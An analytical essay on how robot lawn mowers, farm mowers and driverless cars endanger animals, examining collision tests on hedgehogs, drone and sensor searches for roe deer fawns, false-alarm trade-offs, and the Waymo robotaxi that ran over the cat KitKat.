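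A dead hedgehog is also cold unless warmed, so a mower with a heat sensor could miss it in the test but detect a live one. Such mowers are only now coming to market. The experiments also predate most camera and lidar models, so the finding that no mower detected a hedgehog without contact may not hold for mowers on sale in 2026. The finding that contact can cause severe damage probably still holds, because new sensors don't make the blades less dangerous.

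### How often it happens, and whether it matters to the species

The experiments show that contact with some mowers can seriously injure a hedgehog, but not how often mowers hit hedgehogs in gardens or whether any resulting deaths reduce hedgehog numbers.

Rasmussen and colleagues wrote that rescue centres often admit hedgehogs with cuts and that people increasingly suspected robot mowers, but that nobody had rigorously quantified how often the mowers were the cause. Admissions are a poor measure because they leave out hedgehogs that die on the lawn or crawl under a hedge, and include animals wounded by dogs, string trimmers and ordinary mowers. The staff who treat a cut seldom know what made it. Admissions can also rise because more people have heard of rescue centres.

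Robophilosophy states that commercial robot mowers often kill baby hedgehogs in the dark, which goes further than this evidence allows. They plausibly kill some, given that no mower in the experiments detected a juvenile, but showing that they do so often would require a count. Researchers could get one by putting night cameras in a sample of gardens and recording how many hours the mowers ran, how many hedgehogs visited and how many the mowers hit. They could also photograph the wounds from collision tests to help vets recognise mower injuries.

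The effect on populations is harder still to establish. Hedgehogs are in decline, and Rasmussen and colleagues thought it likely that many individuals would meet several robot mowers in their lifetimes. That is a good reason to investigate, but not every encounter is fatal, and some of the animals that mowers kill would have died that year anyway. Suppose that hedgehog numbers in a district are falling by 3% a year, and that mowers kill one in every hundred animals that would otherwise have survived. The decline would speed up by a third, to about 4% a year. If instead most of the animals killed would have starved over the winter, the mowers would make little difference to the total. Conservationists would need the real figure, as the one in a hundred used here is invented.

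How much this gap matters depends on the reason for protecting hedgehogs. Someone who cares only about the survival of the species has grounds for concern but no proof of harm. But anyone who thinks a hedgehog's suffering matters in itself already has enough evidence from the collision experiments to justify a cheap precaution.

### Blades and guards

Changing the blades and housing has the best evidence, since some models in the experiments consistently did no damage. It also works when every sensor has failed, and it protects frogs and toads as well as hedgehogs if the gap under the housing is small enough. Blades can sit further inside the housing, the housing can reach closer to the ground, and hinged blades can fold back when they hit something solid. These ideas are sensible, but each needs its own collision test, including one with juveniles.

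The further the blades sit from the side of the mower, the wider the strip of long grass it leaves beside a wall or flower bed, and owners have to trim that strip by hand. Manufacturers are now competing to get rid of it. Ubergizmo's *Sunseeker Unveiled S7 LiDAR Ultra AWD 3000 Robot Mower* (2026) describes an optional trimmer head that, according to the company, cuts right up to the boundary. TechRadar's *This new robot lawn mower comes with its own infrared hedgehog-spotter* reports that the Anthbot R7, another mower shown in September 2026, carries a string trimmer on a movable arm with its own safety camera.

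The housing gives animals less protection from a trimmer that reaches beyond it, and such a trimmer cuts along hedges and borders, where a hedgehog is quite likely to be. Collision tests on the main blades don't measure this danger, so anyone who repeats the experiments on new models should test the trimmers too.

### Detecting the hedgehog first

HAPPY HEDGEHOG is a prototype mower meant to stop before it touches a hedgehog. Bendel, who designed LADYBIRD, started the project, and four students built the mower at his university between June 2019 and January 2020. A thermal camera detects warm objects. When it finds one, image recognition software examines the object more closely, with a lamp on top of the mower to help at night. If the software identifies a hedgehog, the mower stops work. The original plan also mentioned driving the hedgehog away and informing the owner.

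The team trained the software on hundreds of photographs, and Robophilosophy states that the prototype can identify a hedgehog "quite accurately", which is too vague to compare with other results. A buyer would want to know the miss rate, which is the share of encounters with a hedgehog in which the mower does not detect it, and how often the mower stops needlessly. The buyer would also want to know whether the hedgehogs were alive, how far away they were, and whether grass partly hid them. Many photographs of hedgehogs show the face, but a mower may approach a curled-up hedgehog from behind.

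The hedgehog is safe only if both stages succeed. The second stage is meant to prevent needless stops, for example for a stone still warm from the sun. But few things on a lawn at night are both warm and the size of a hedgehog, so it would be safer for the mower to stop for all of them and carry on only if the picture clearly shows something harmless. Even then, the thermal camera would have trouble detecting a hedgehog on a hot evening, or one that has curled up and hidden its warm face and belly.

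False alarms would be less disruptive if the mower switched off its blades and kept moving. *Eyes on the Grass* (Beckers, Waes and colleagues, 2025) describes a mower that does this to spare wild plants. It is a commercial robot fitted with a camera about 20 centimetres above the ground, a small computer, and a switch for the blades. The added equipment draws about 5 watts on top of the mower's usual 36, which shortens each run by about 12%.

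The mower first tours the lawn with its blades off, taking photographs. A neural network turns each one into a list of 2,048 numbers, so that patches that look alike get similar lists. When the mower later photographs the grass ahead, the software calculates how familiar it looks:

$$\rho = \frac{k}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} d_j + \varepsilon}$$

Here the *d* terms are the distances between the new list and the *k* most similar ones from the same lawn, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If ρ is above a set threshold, the mower treats the patch as ordinary grass and cuts it; otherwise the blades stay off.

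This comes close to the precautionary rule of cutting only what the machine recognises as safe to cut. A hedgehog should look unusual on a lawn, so the mower might spare it even if its training images included no hedgehogs. Beckers and colleagues did not test this, and there are reasons to doubt it. They used a network trained on pictures of plants, a small animal might barely change the numbers the network computes for a whole photograph, and an ordinary camera needs light. The wheels could still run over an animal after the blades had stopped. But a false alarm would only leave a patch of grass uncut until another day, so the threshold could be set very cautiously.

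Manufacturers are starting to sell robot mowers that detect animals by their heat. The Anthbot R7 has infrared animal detection, and the Sunseeker S7, expected in February 2027, will offer an infrared camera as an optional extra to protect nocturnal animals such as hedgehogs. Ubergizmo calls the camera a standout feature but gives no figures for how well it works.

Passing the existing safety test would not show that a mower is safe for hedgehogs. If a manufacturer relies on a non-contact sensor to slow the mower before impact, SIST requires that sensor to respond to a rigid cylinder 40 centimetres tall and 7 centimetres across, at the temperature of its surroundings. A sensor could pass even if it scanned only well above the height of a hedgehog's back. A heat sensor that detected every hedgehog on the lawn would fail, because the cylinder is no warmer than its surroundings.

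### Keeping the mower in at night

The simplest remedy is to mow by day, when hedgehogs are usually asleep in their nests. This needs no new equipment, even with old mowers, and almost eliminates the time that mower and hedgehog share the lawn. It probably does not harm the grass. Singh and colleagues describe a Florida trial in which a robot mowed only between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m. In spring and autumn, its lawn was greener and more even than one cut weekly by a conventional mower.

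Mowing only by day does not protect every hedgehog. Some are active at dusk or dawn, and a sick one may be out at noon. A fixed timetable can also leave the mower running in the dark as the seasons change, since in much of Europe 8 p.m. is light in June and dark in October. Manufacturers could avoid this by tying the default schedule to local sunrise and sunset, with a margin at each end. Other animals, such as frogs and lizards, may be on the lawn by day, and a well-guarded blade protects them better than a daytime schedule does.

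For most households, the inconvenience of daytime mowing is that children and pets are also in the garden then. An owner might reasonably have chosen night mowing to keep a toddler away from the machine. The robot can instead mow while the children are at school or indoors, which is easy to arrange on a small lawn but harder on one that takes all day to mow.

Golf courses have more to lose if robots stop mowing at night. The USGA, which governs golf in the United States, describes a four-year European project in which robots mowed trial plots every day. Some of these plots tended to have less disease than conventionally mown ones, probably because frequent mowing removed the dew. The benefit depended on having enough robots to mow almost continuously through the night. It was also small in absolute terms, because disease affected no more than 3.5% of the worst-hit grass.

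Fewer than 10% of the golfers surveyed disliked the robots, but some of them worried that the machines would scare or hurt wildlife, while others asked why they couldn't mow only at night. Mowing only at night increases the risk to wildlife, so a course that does so has more reason than a household to pay for heat cameras and to choose a model that has done no damage in collision tests.

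## Detecting an animal in time: machines in farm fields

Farm mowers are far wider and faster than garden robots. A modern one can cut a strip 14 metres wide at more than 15 km/h. The first cuts of spring come when roe deer, hares and ground-nesting birds have young in the grass. Most farm mowers still have a driver, so research on the danger to these animals has mainly looked at driven machines. A driverless mower would meet the same animals with nobody in the cab to respond to a warning.

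### Why young animals stay put

A roe deer fawn spends most of its first four to six weeks hidden alone in tall vegetation. Its mother visits three to seven times a day, according to *Use of aerial thermography to reduce mortality of roe deer fawns* (Cukor, Bartoška and colleagues, 2019). When threatened, the fawn presses itself to the ground and lies still, which keeps it in the path of an approaching mower. Newborn fawns also have almost no scent. This protects them from foxes but not from mowers, and *Der Fliegende Wildretter in Aktion* (Wimmer, Israel and colleagues) points out that it makes them hard to find with dogs.

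Leverets (young hares) lie low in the same way, and a mower can kill a partridge or pheasant sitting on her eggs. *Automatic Detection of Animals in Mowing Operations Using Thermal Cameras* (Steen, Villa-Henriksen and colleagues, 2012) adds that even adult foxes and deer, which run, may not escape a wide, fast machine.

The dangerous period for fawns is short. In *Ergebnisse aus dem bayerischen Forschungsprojekt „Reduktion von Mähtod bei Wildtieren“*, Stehr (2026) estimated the birth dates of 1,387 fawns in Bavaria. Half the births fell between 10 and 21 May, and the average date was about two and a half weeks earlier than decades ago. Fawns move around much more from their third week, so by the end of May a meadow can hold both fawns that freeze and fawns that run.

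Farmers have long tried to get does to move their fawns before mowing. In a Swedish study that Cukor and colleagues describe, does moved 18 of 22 fawns on the same day that black plastic sacks were put up on poles nearby. But later trials found less effect. In Norway, Vogler (2025), in *Data from: Saving Bambi from the mower?*, counted fawns by drone in 107 fields on two successive mornings. About half the fields had plastic bags on sticks put up between the counts, and the bags had little or no effect. Cukor, Matějka Košinová and colleagues (2025), in *No Effect of a Commercially Used Odor Repellent for Roe Deer*, had no more success with smells.

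Stehr's results suggest why trials of scaring devices need a comparison group. Fawns wearing satellite collars left the field 101 times in 89 trials with sacks, alarms or similar devices, but they also left 24 times in 30 trials without any. A study that counted only departures after the devices were set up would credit them with some departures that would have happened anyway. The devices helped, mostly by discouraging fawns from coming in, but on average half the fawns were in the field when the trial ended, and someone has to find those fawns to protect them.

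### How many animals die

The most widely cited estimate of how many animals farm machines kill is almost fifty years old. Steen and colleagues report that the machines killed at least 84,000 roe deer fawns, 153,000 hares, 249,000 pheasants and 69,000 grey partridges in Germany in a year. The figures come from Kittler's survey of the 1976/77 hunting year in North Rhine-Westphalia. He presumably scaled the results up to all of West Germany.

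Later papers sometimes misreport this estimate. According to Steen and colleagues, 84,000 fawns equalled 14.5% of the number of roe deer that hunters killed in a year, but Cukor and colleagues (2025) instead give 14.5% as the share of fawns lost to mowing. They also conclude that mowers must now kill hundreds of thousands of fawns a year in Central Europe, because machines have become so much more efficient since the 1970s. That is possible, but people have also started to search many fields before mowing. The German Wildlife Foundation estimates that mowing kills 50,000 to 100,000 deer a year in Germany alone, according to BBC Wildlife (2025).

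Official counts are much lower. Swiss hunting statistics record 1,700 fawns a year, but Wild beim Wild's *Do farmers protect roe deer fawns during hay harvesting?* (2022), from a campaigning website, puts the true number considerably higher. The higher figure is probably right, since a driver may never notice a dead fawn in the cut grass, let alone report it.

A three-year Swedish study estimated that mowing kills 25–44% of each year's fawns. However, *Methoden zur Reduktion von Mähtod bei Wildtieren am Beispiel von Rehkitzen* (2020), a report from Bavaria's state agricultural research centre, the Bayerische Landesanstalt für Landwirtschaft, notes that the Swedish researchers counted every radio-marked fawn still in the field at mowing time as a potential victim. Some of those fawns might have escaped.

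Estimated leveret mortality ranges from 17% to 44% in grass and forage fields but only 2% to 4% in barley and wheat, so mowing seems much more dangerous to leverets than the grain harvest. But a Danish study cited by Steen and colleagues found no link between the amount of grassland and the proportion of young hares in the population.

All these figures are for machines with human drivers. Tens of thousands of fawn deaths a year seems a reasonable estimate for Germany, but it is little help in predicting how many fawns driverless mowers would kill. That prediction would require the number of deaths per hectare for machines of a given width and speed. A small robot could stop sooner than a tractor, but it would have to make more passes over the same field.

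### Searching from the air before mowing

A drone with a thermal camera can search a meadow before the mower arrives. The best time is shortly after dawn, when the grass is cold and a fawn is typically 5 to 10 °C warmer than its surroundings. Flying higher covers more ground but leaves fewer pixels on each animal. If the camera points straight down from height *h*, has a field of view *θ* and records *n* pixels across the image, each pixel covers a strip of ground of width

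$$s = \frac{2h\tan(\theta/2)}{n}$$

The camera in Cukor and colleagues' 2019 study had a field of view (*θ*) of 45 degrees and an image width (*n*) of 640 pixels, so at 50 metres each pixel covered about 6.5 centimetres. That was roughly the maximum height for finding a curled-up fawn, which is about 20 centimetres across, because they wanted an animal to span at least three pixels in each direction. In test flights over larger targets (containers of lukewarm water), the pilot found all of them from up to 100 metres and nine out of ten from 120 metres.

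Researchers made 13 flights over Czech alfalfa fields and found 24 fawns, which gamekeepers carried to safety. After the harvest, the researchers walked the fields and found no dead fawns, so they reported a success rate of "up to 100%". The result is encouraging, but nobody knew how many fawns were in the fields before the flights. A fawn missed from the air might have run away or gone unnoticed on the walk afterwards.

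In *Thermal-UAV assisted detection and relocation of roe deer fawns in managed grasslands*, Kjellander, van der Heide and colleagues measured how many fawns a drone search misses. They marked 40 fawns, mostly with radio collars, days or weeks before mowing. A drone pilot who did not know where the fawns were then searched the fields and found 22 of the 24 marked fawns in fields due for mowing. The miss rate was 8%, though with so few animals the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 26%. All 22 survived for at least four days after people moved them.

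The Bavarian centre got much worse results in 2019, when three teams tried several methods over 20 days. The cheaper of two drones found 57% of the animals, the professional model only 30%, and a heat sensor carried on foot 67%. The teams were still learning to use the equipment, which probably explains part of the gap, and the report stresses how much experience each method takes. An experienced pilot on a cold morning may well find more than nine fawns in ten, but a farmer who has just bought a drone shouldn't expect to do as well.

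Drones also raise false alarms. Earth mounds warmed by the sun can match a fawn in size and shape, according to Wimmer and colleagues, and a bed can stay visible to the camera for hours after the fawn has left. In Norway, 25 of 26 ground checks agreed with the thermal images, though most such checks are better at revealing false alarms than fawns the camera missed. Cukor and colleagues (2025) used a drone with a zoom camera to inspect each warm spot without descending, which let them tell fawns from hares.

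A pilot has time for this second look because the mower is not yet moving. Wimmer and colleagues consider this separation of searching from mowing one of the main advantages of drones. But after the search, a doe can give birth in the field or a fawn can wander back. Rescuers sometimes put fawns under laundry baskets until the mowing is over, but they can't leave them there all day.

The larger difficulty is finding enough people to search the fields. Wimmer and colleagues put the search time at 4 minutes per hectare by drone, compared with 166 minutes on foot. But a modern mower can cut more than 100 hectares in a day, and thermal searches work best for a few hours in the morning. The Bavarian centre calculated that each mower would need five or six teams of two or three people. Germany is trying to increase the supply of drones with €2.1 million in subsidies in 2026, according to DroneXL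 (2026). At up to €3,000 per drone, this would subsidise at least 700 drones, but it does not cover the wages of operators.

Teams could save time if they knew where fawns were most likely to lie and searched only there. Cukor and colleagues cite research in which about 60% of fawns in grassland lay within 50 metres of the field's edge, and suggest starting there. *Spatial scaling in bed-site selection by roe deer fawns*, which draws on more than 600 beds, recommends paying particular attention to dense vegetation, probably far from woods and roads. These findings don't necessarily conflict, since the edge of a field can be far from a wood, but both imply that a team searching only the edges would miss many fawns.

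### Sensors on the mower

A sensor on the mower needs no extra people and checks the grass seconds before the blades arrive, so an animal has little time to return after the check. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) tried this with heat sensors. Farmers mow in warm, sunny weather, and the sensors also responded to patches of grass that had heated up. DLR's *Rescue from mowers* concludes that a busy farmer won't accept frequent false alarms.

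Steen and colleagues used a thermal camera and image processing to distinguish animals from warm grass. On a summer day in Denmark, at 22–24 °C, they drove a tractor at up to 15 km/h past a caged rabbit and a caged chicken. Their software first filtered each image to enhance bright spots about the size of an animal and suppress broad warm patches. It then compared the brightest point in each image with those in the previous ten, and reported an animal only if something stood out in the same area for three images in a row.

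In ordinary grass, the software detected the animals in 83 of the 86 images in which a person could see them, but in dense grass it detected the chicken in only 4 of 15. Feathers keep heat in, so the chicken was a harder target than the rabbit regardless of the grass. Cukor and colleagues later reported a 100% success rate for this method, which leaves out the dense grass. The 86 images also exclude any in which the grass hid the animal from people, and they came from seven passes, so they represent far fewer than 86 separate encounters.

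The Austrian manufacturer Pöttinger sells a sensor bar called Sensosafe. Small lamps spaced 11.5 centimetres apart shine near-infrared light, which people cannot see, down into the crop. According to Pöttinger's *SENSOSAFE*, brown fur and plants reflect this light at different intensities, and a sensor beside each lamp measures the difference. Because the bar supplies its own light and does not measure heat, it can work at night or in hot sunshine.

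*Innovation Farm testet Wildtierretter*, from the chamber of agriculture in Lower Austria, describes 84 trials in which testers hid deer pelts in the crop. The bar detected 92% of them. In grass 30 centimetres high it detected every pelt, even at 24 km/h, but it detected fewer in very dense crops. The tractor's speed had no measurable effect on detection, while the visible area of the pelt had a large effect. Steen and colleagues also found that vegetation affected detection more than speed did.

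The 8% miss rate matches that of the best drone study, but testers had placed the pelts, while the fawns in the drone study had hidden themselves. The testers also kept the sensor bar at its highest sensitivity throughout, and the account gives no number of false stops. A sensor can achieve a low miss rate by responding to nearly everything, so the 92% detection rate is hard to judge without that number.

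Some evidence also comes from ordinary farm work. *Sensor rettet Leben* (2021), an article in the German farming magazine top agrar, describes two contractors who mowed about 400 hectares with an early version of the bar. It found 65 fawns, or one for every six hectares, after farmers and hunters had gone through the fields with dogs, sacks or drones. In the Czech alfalfa, which nobody had searched before, the drone found about one for every five hectares. Either the earlier searches had missed many fawns, or the contractors' fields had unusually many.

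The contractors said that false alarms were extremely rare and that they had found no dead animals in the cut grass. But both are hunters who paid for the equipment themselves, and neither kept a formal count, so the 65 fawns are better evidence than the lack of reported failures.

### Stopping in time

Detection helps only if the machine can react before it reaches the animal. A machine moving at speed *v* travels some distance before the brakes begin to act and a further distance while they slow it down. If the delay is *t* and the deceleration is *a*, the total is

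$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Suppose a driverless mower travels at 12 km/h, or 3.33 metres per second, takes half a second to react and brakes at 2 m/s². It covers 1.7 metres before braking and 2.8 metres while braking, so it needs about 4.4 metres to stop. The table adds other speeds and a one-second reaction time, roughly what an alert driver might achieve. All the distances are illustrative, and wet grass or a slope would lengthen them.

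| Speed | Half-second delay | One-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 8 km/h | 2.3 m | 3.5 m |
| 12 km/h | 4.4 m | 6.1 m |
| 15 km/h | 6.4 m | 8.5 m |

For mowers behind the tractor, Sensosafe's sensors scan the ground about 5.8 metres ahead of the blades. On these assumptions, a driver could stop in time at up to about 11.6 km/h. In the presentation *Vorstellung Assistenzsystem SENSOSAFE*, a Pöttinger product manager similarly gives a practical limit of about 10 km/h, constrained by the driver's reaction time (Reininger, 2026). Replacing the driver with a system that reacts in half a second would raise the calculated limit to about 14 km/h. Above that speed, the mower would need sensors that reach further ahead.

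The sensors at the front of the tractor scan only 1.7 metres ahead of the blades, a distance the mower covers in 0.76 seconds at 8 km/h. The mower can't stop in that distance, so a store of pressurised oil lifts the cutting unit within 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. The blades then pass over the fawn, and the driver has up to 1.8 seconds at this speed to stop the tractor before its front tyres reach the animal. The contractors found that hard braking made the front of the tractor dip, which could bring the mower down on the fawn, so they stiffened the suspension.

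Automatic lifting would help on side-mounted mowers too, but Pöttinger worries that lifting them suddenly could make the tractor unstable. A driverless machine would have the same mechanical problem, however good its software.

The mower also keeps moving while the software checks more images. If a camera takes nine images a second, waiting from the first image to the third adds 0.22 seconds, during which a mower at 12 km/h travels another 0.74 metres. A drone survey avoids much of this problem, because a driverless mower could receive the fawn's coordinates before entering the field and keep well away, provided the fawn stayed where it was.

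### What false alarms cost

Suppose that a mower's software divides the ground into windows of one square metre and checks each for an animal. A hectare contains 10,000 windows. If the software raises one false alarm per 1,000 windows, it is right about 99.9% of the empty ground but still makes ten needless stops per hectare. These figures are illustrative, but a real mower can easily cut ten hectares an hour. At that rate, it would make 100 needless stops for each hour of mowing. If each stop took 30 seconds, they would add 50 minutes.

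Fawns are so scarce that nearly all the stops would be needless. The German contractors found one fawn for every six hectares, and at that rate there would be about 60 false stops per fawn. To bring that down to one, the software would have to make no more than one mistake in about 60,000 windows. Steen and colleagues' software wrongly reported an animal in one of roughly 1,100 images that contained none. One error is too few to establish a rate, but a system that performed at about that level could do very well in a short test and still be unusable on a farm.

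Turning down the sensitivity reduces false stops but raises the miss rate. Reininger recommends high sensitivity in lush, dense grass and lower sensitivity where the grass is thin and patchy. The contractors also turned it down in fields with many molehills. This helps keep the mower moving, but a fawn in a field full of molehills gets less protection than a fawn in one with few.

Requiring a detection in several consecutive images removes brief errors, such as those from electronic noise. It helps much less with a warm molehill, which looks like an animal in every image. A second kind of sensor can help if it fails in different circumstances. For example, a molehill might be as warm as a fawn but reflect near-infrared light differently, although dead brown grass can cause errors in the near-infrared sensor.

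Farmers have their own reasons to accept some delay. A carcass in the feed can give cattle botulism, an often fatal form of poisoning, and Steen and colleagues also mention the stress on a driver who has to kill an injured animal. The contractors charged an extra €12 an hour for using the bar, just under €50 on a typical farm. Most customers paid, and the contractors kept the bar folded up on farms that refused.

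### Animals missing from the training data

Many cameras use software trained on labelled pictures to recognise particular animals. Such software can be very good at a narrow task. The detector in *Efficient Endangered Deer Species Monitoring with UAV Aerial Imagery and Deep Learning* (2025) found a deer that the people labelling the photographs had missed, but the team planned to collect another set of images to extend the work to pampas deer. Some German fawn rescuers may soon use drone software trained only on fawns. DroneXL recommends this kind of software because generic detectors tend to do badly at finding fawns, but it might miss young hares entirely.

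Differences between training pictures and the field matter too. *Geofenced Unmanned Aerial Robotic Defender for Deer Detection and Deterrence (GUARD)* (Temesgen, Jerez and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone built to chase deer off a vegetable farm in Minnesota. Its detector was trained on pictures of barasingha, a deer from South Asia. This may work, since deer species look fairly alike, but the paper also cites an experiment in which software trained on clean stock photographs did poorly on pictures from real farms.

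One remedy is a general animal detector, which puts every species into a single category. MegaDetector, which ecologists use to sort photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, works this way. Such a detector can recognise a species missing from its training data if the animal shares enough features, such as legs, ears and a head, with the animals it was trained on. It is likely to have difficulty detecting a curled-up fawn when only a patch of its back is visible between the stems. *Real-time Deer Detection and Warning in Connected Vehicles via Thermal Sensing* (2025) states that animals vary so much in natural surroundings that they are significantly harder for software to recognise consistently than pedestrians in a city.

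Another remedy is open-set recognition, in which the software can answer "unknown". An ordinary classifier gives each category a score *z* and usually converts the scores to probabilities with the formula

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities always add up to one, so the classifier has to divide them among the categories it was trained on. Suppose those categories are grass, stones and fawns, and a leveret produces scores of 2, 1 and 0.5. The probabilities are then about 63%, 23% and 14%, and the classifier labels the leveret as grass. A simple open-set method adds a minimum probability, say 80%. If no category reaches it, the classifier reports "unknown" and the mower stops.

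This approach can fail because classifiers can give very high confidence scores to things that were not in their training data. A leveret under a thick layer of leaves might score 95% for grass, partly because most of the picture is grass. Methods that score how familiar an image looks, like the one in the mower that spares wild plants, can catch some of these mistakes. But an unusual clump of clover may also look unfamiliar, so these methods also need a limit that balances missed animals against false stops.

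A machine can detect an animal by its heat without being trained to recognise it. *Optimising observing strategies for monitoring animals using drone-mounted thermal infrared cameras* (2018) describes a search for lapwing nests in which a thermal camera could pick out eggs that ordinary colour footage did not show. HAPPY HEDGEHOG's first check also relies on heat. But frogs and lizards are close to the temperature of their surroundings, so a heat sensor offers them little protection.

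Movement is another general cue. It could help a driverless mower detect an adult deer or an older fawn running away, but not a young fawn lying still. The software would have to distinguish the animal's movement from grass moving in the wind and from the shift of the whole view as the mower drives forward.

The last option is for the machine to stop for anything it does not recognise as crop, which applies the precautionary rule to a meadow. Sensosafe already comes close to this, since it responds to any departure from the light that plants normally reflect. According to Reininger, it also detects hares, pheasants and sometimes even small rodents. Because it relies on reflected light, bare or brown patches can trigger it, and it may miss a fawn covered by grass. The rule therefore works best in an even, green meadow and would be harder to apply in a ripe wheat field, where the crop itself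 is brown.

### Insects and soil animals

None of these methods can spare insects, because a mower can't stop for each one. Changing how and when farmers mow is more promising. AGES's *ISM*, an Austrian project on mowing techniques that harm fewer insects, found that death rates differed between insect groups. Wild bees and honeybees were seldom killed, mainly because few of them were on the meadows at mowing time. A driverless mower could work when few insects are about, though those hours may be worse for deer or hares.

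Weeding robots pose a different danger from mowers, because a mechanical hoe cuts through the top layer of soil, where it may strike beetles, earthworms and the larvae of ground-nesting bees. A machine that burns individual weeds with a laser affects much less ground. A fair comparison would also have to include the herbicide that either robot replaces. Mowing trials can't show how much harm a hoe does, because mower blades pass above the soil. Researchers would have to count the animals in matching plots before and after each treatment.

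## Keeping track of an animal and choosing a response

A machine can detect an animal in good time and still run it over. Shortly before midnight on 27 October 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi pulled away from a kerb in San Francisco and killed KitKat, a cat that lived in a corner shop. The taxi had been standing still, with the cat beside or under it, for long enough to detect the cat many times.

A robotaxi is heavier and faster than a domestic robot and has traffic behind it, but any machine whose sensors do not cover the space underneath it can fail in the same way. Accidents with mowers and vacuum cleaners are seldom documented by a video, several witnesses and a report to a regulator.

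### Two accounts and a video

Three days after KitKat died, Waymo stated that a cat had "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". But two people who had just left a bar told Mission Local (2025), a San Francisco news site, that the cat had sat in front of the car for about seven seconds before walking underneath. Only a very fast reaction can save a cat that runs under a moving car, whereas a stationary car can avoid hurting a cat in front of it by staying where it is.

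Mission Local's managing editor, Joe Eskenazi, argued on the KQED podcast *Death, Robotaxis, and a Cat Named KitKat* that both accounts could be true but that Waymo's left out the first part of the story. Then, in December, the shop's owner released his security camera footage. According to Mission Local, it shows that the cat was under the car, near the front right tyre, for about 25 seconds before the car left. A woman crouched down and tried to get the cat out, but the cat retreated further under the car and she stepped back. Within seconds, the car drove off and its rear right tyre ran over the cat's hindquarters.

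Waymo had already given much the same account in a November report to NHTSA (2025), the US road safety regulator. The report does not name KitKat, but the time, city and details match. According to the report, the cat was sitting partly under the front right corner of the car, which probably explains why the witnesses remembered it in front of the car and the journalists who watched the video placed it underneath.

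The cat's last movement, deeper under the car, came just before the car left, so "darted" may refer to that. In The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025), a Waymo spokeswoman said the company had not mentioned the woman because it did not want to suggest that she was to blame. That is a decent reason for leaving out the woman, but it does not justify leaving out how long the cat had been there.

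Nobody outside Waymo knows what the car's software detected. Mission Local, which interviewed Missy Cummings, the head of a robotics centre at George Mason University, concluded that the car had almost certainly detected the cat in front of it. Waymo's staff later watched the car's footage, which suggests that the cameras recorded the cat, but not that the software recognised it as an animal or even detected an object.

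### The blind zone

Waymo confirmed to the New York Times that its cars have no sensors underneath. The company designs them to have no blind spots around the vehicle, and its spokeswoman pointed out that human drivers can't see the road below their cars either. Experts told Mission Local that sensors under a car would quickly get too dirty to work.

Smaller robots often have a blind zone in front as well, because the body hides the ground close to it. Suppose that a sensor sits at height *H*, a distance *a* behind the front edge of the body, and that the edge is at height *b*. By similar triangles, the body hides the ground for a distance

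$$x = \frac{a\,b}{H-b}$$

in front of the edge. A mower with a sensor 30 centimetres up, mounted 20 centimetres behind an edge that is 20 centimetres high, would have a blind strip 40 centimetres deep. An animal sticks up into the line of sight, so it disappears a little later than the ground does, but a hedgehog 12 centimetres tall would be completely out of view for the last 16 centimetres. I have invented these measurements, though a real mower's could easily be similar.

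A machine's hazard zone is the area in which it can cause injury. On a mower, this is mostly the area around the blades and wheels, just behind the blind strip, so an animal goes out of view shortly before it is in the most danger.

KitKat's owner and the woman in the video, Meg Brigman, both suggested fitting sensors under the cars. This may be easier on indoor robots such as vacuum cleaners, because their undersides stay fairly clean and many models already have downward-facing sensors that keep them from falling down stairs. Wet grass would soon cover the underside of a mower, so a sensor on the charging station that checks the space under the mower before it leaves might work better.

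### Remembering what went underneath

Cummings argued that driverless cars lack "object permanence", the understanding, which even very young children have, that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. She argued that the software immediately loses track of anything that goes under the car because these vehicles have no memory. Taken literally, this claim is too strong, because tracking software commonly keeps a pedestrian on its map for a moment after a parked van hides them. But it may not do the same for something beneath the machine, and the navigation package Nav2 by default clears whatever its map shows under the robot.

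To keep track of hidden animals, a machine needs a separate record of each thing it detects, with a position that it updates from one image to the next. It also needs a map of its own blind zone. When a record ends at the edge of that zone, the software can infer that the thing went in, rather than treating it as a false detection or as something that has left. The sensors then monitor the zone's edges. An animal can get out only by crossing one, so if the sensors detect nothing coming out, the animal is probably still there.

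How probable this is depends on the animal and the sensors. Let *q* be the chance that the animal leaves in any one second, and *d* the chance that the sensors detect it leaving. If *t* seconds pass and the sensors detect nothing leaving, the probability that the animal is still underneath is

$$P = \frac{(1-q)^t}{(1-q)^t + (1-d)\left(1-(1-q)^t\right)}$$

Suppose a cat has a 5% chance of leaving each second, and the sensors detect 90% of departures. *P* is about 79% after 25 seconds and 2% after two minutes, which still isn't low enough to ignore. In the earlier example of the unidentified object on the lawn, even the person who put the lower value on a hedgehog wanted the mower to stop if the chance was above 1 in 120. If the cat is asleep and has only a 0.5% chance of leaving each second, *P* is still 92% after two minutes. A fixed timer would therefore suit a restless cat much better than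 a sleeping one.

If the software records that an object went under the machine and did not come out, it will protect a tortoise as well as a cat without identifying either, though the machine will sometimes wait for a plastic bag. But the software can't keep track of an animal that the sensors never detected. A kitten may crawl under a mower that is charging overnight with its sensors off, so a machine that has just started up has to check underneath or assume that something may be there.

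The behaviour of people nearby can also indicate that an animal is at risk. A driver who had never noticed KitKat could still have noticed a woman kneeling by the front tyre. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who specialises in automotive technology, told the New York Times that Waymo's cars predict people's movements well and can interpret a police officer's hand signals, but that this one probably couldn't recognise her crouching as a possible sign of a problem.

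A rule that a parked machine waits for a while after anyone has crouched beside it would have given her more time, even if the car didn't understand why she was there. On a busy street, this rule would delay taxis whenever someone crouched beside one to tie a shoelace, but it would cause few unnecessary delays in a garden, where people seldom kneel beside a mower without a reason.

### Whether human drivers are worse

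Defenders of Waymo pointed out that human drivers kill animals all the time. In The New York Times' *Waymo Was on a Roll in San Francisco* (2025), the city's animal control agency says cars kill hundreds of animals there each year. That week, the agency's cooler held 12 cats that had probably been hit by cars. *Waymo hits a dog*, by the campaigning group No Kill Advocacy Center, counts at least 14 collisions between Waymo cars and animals from mid-2021 to late 2025, with five deaths.

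These totals don't show whether people or Waymo's cars are more dangerous to cats, because people drive far more miles. A fair comparison would need deaths per mile. San Francisco does not track how many animals cars kill, and *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the American road safety institute IIHS, notes that companies have to report crashes but not mileage, although Waymo does provide its mileage. Waymo reports 91% fewer serious crashes than human drivers have over the same distance, but running over a cat at 5 mph would not count as a serious crash. *The Death of KitKat*, an article in the newsletter Changing Lanes, is right that three collisions with animals, across two companies and two and a half years, are not statistically significant.

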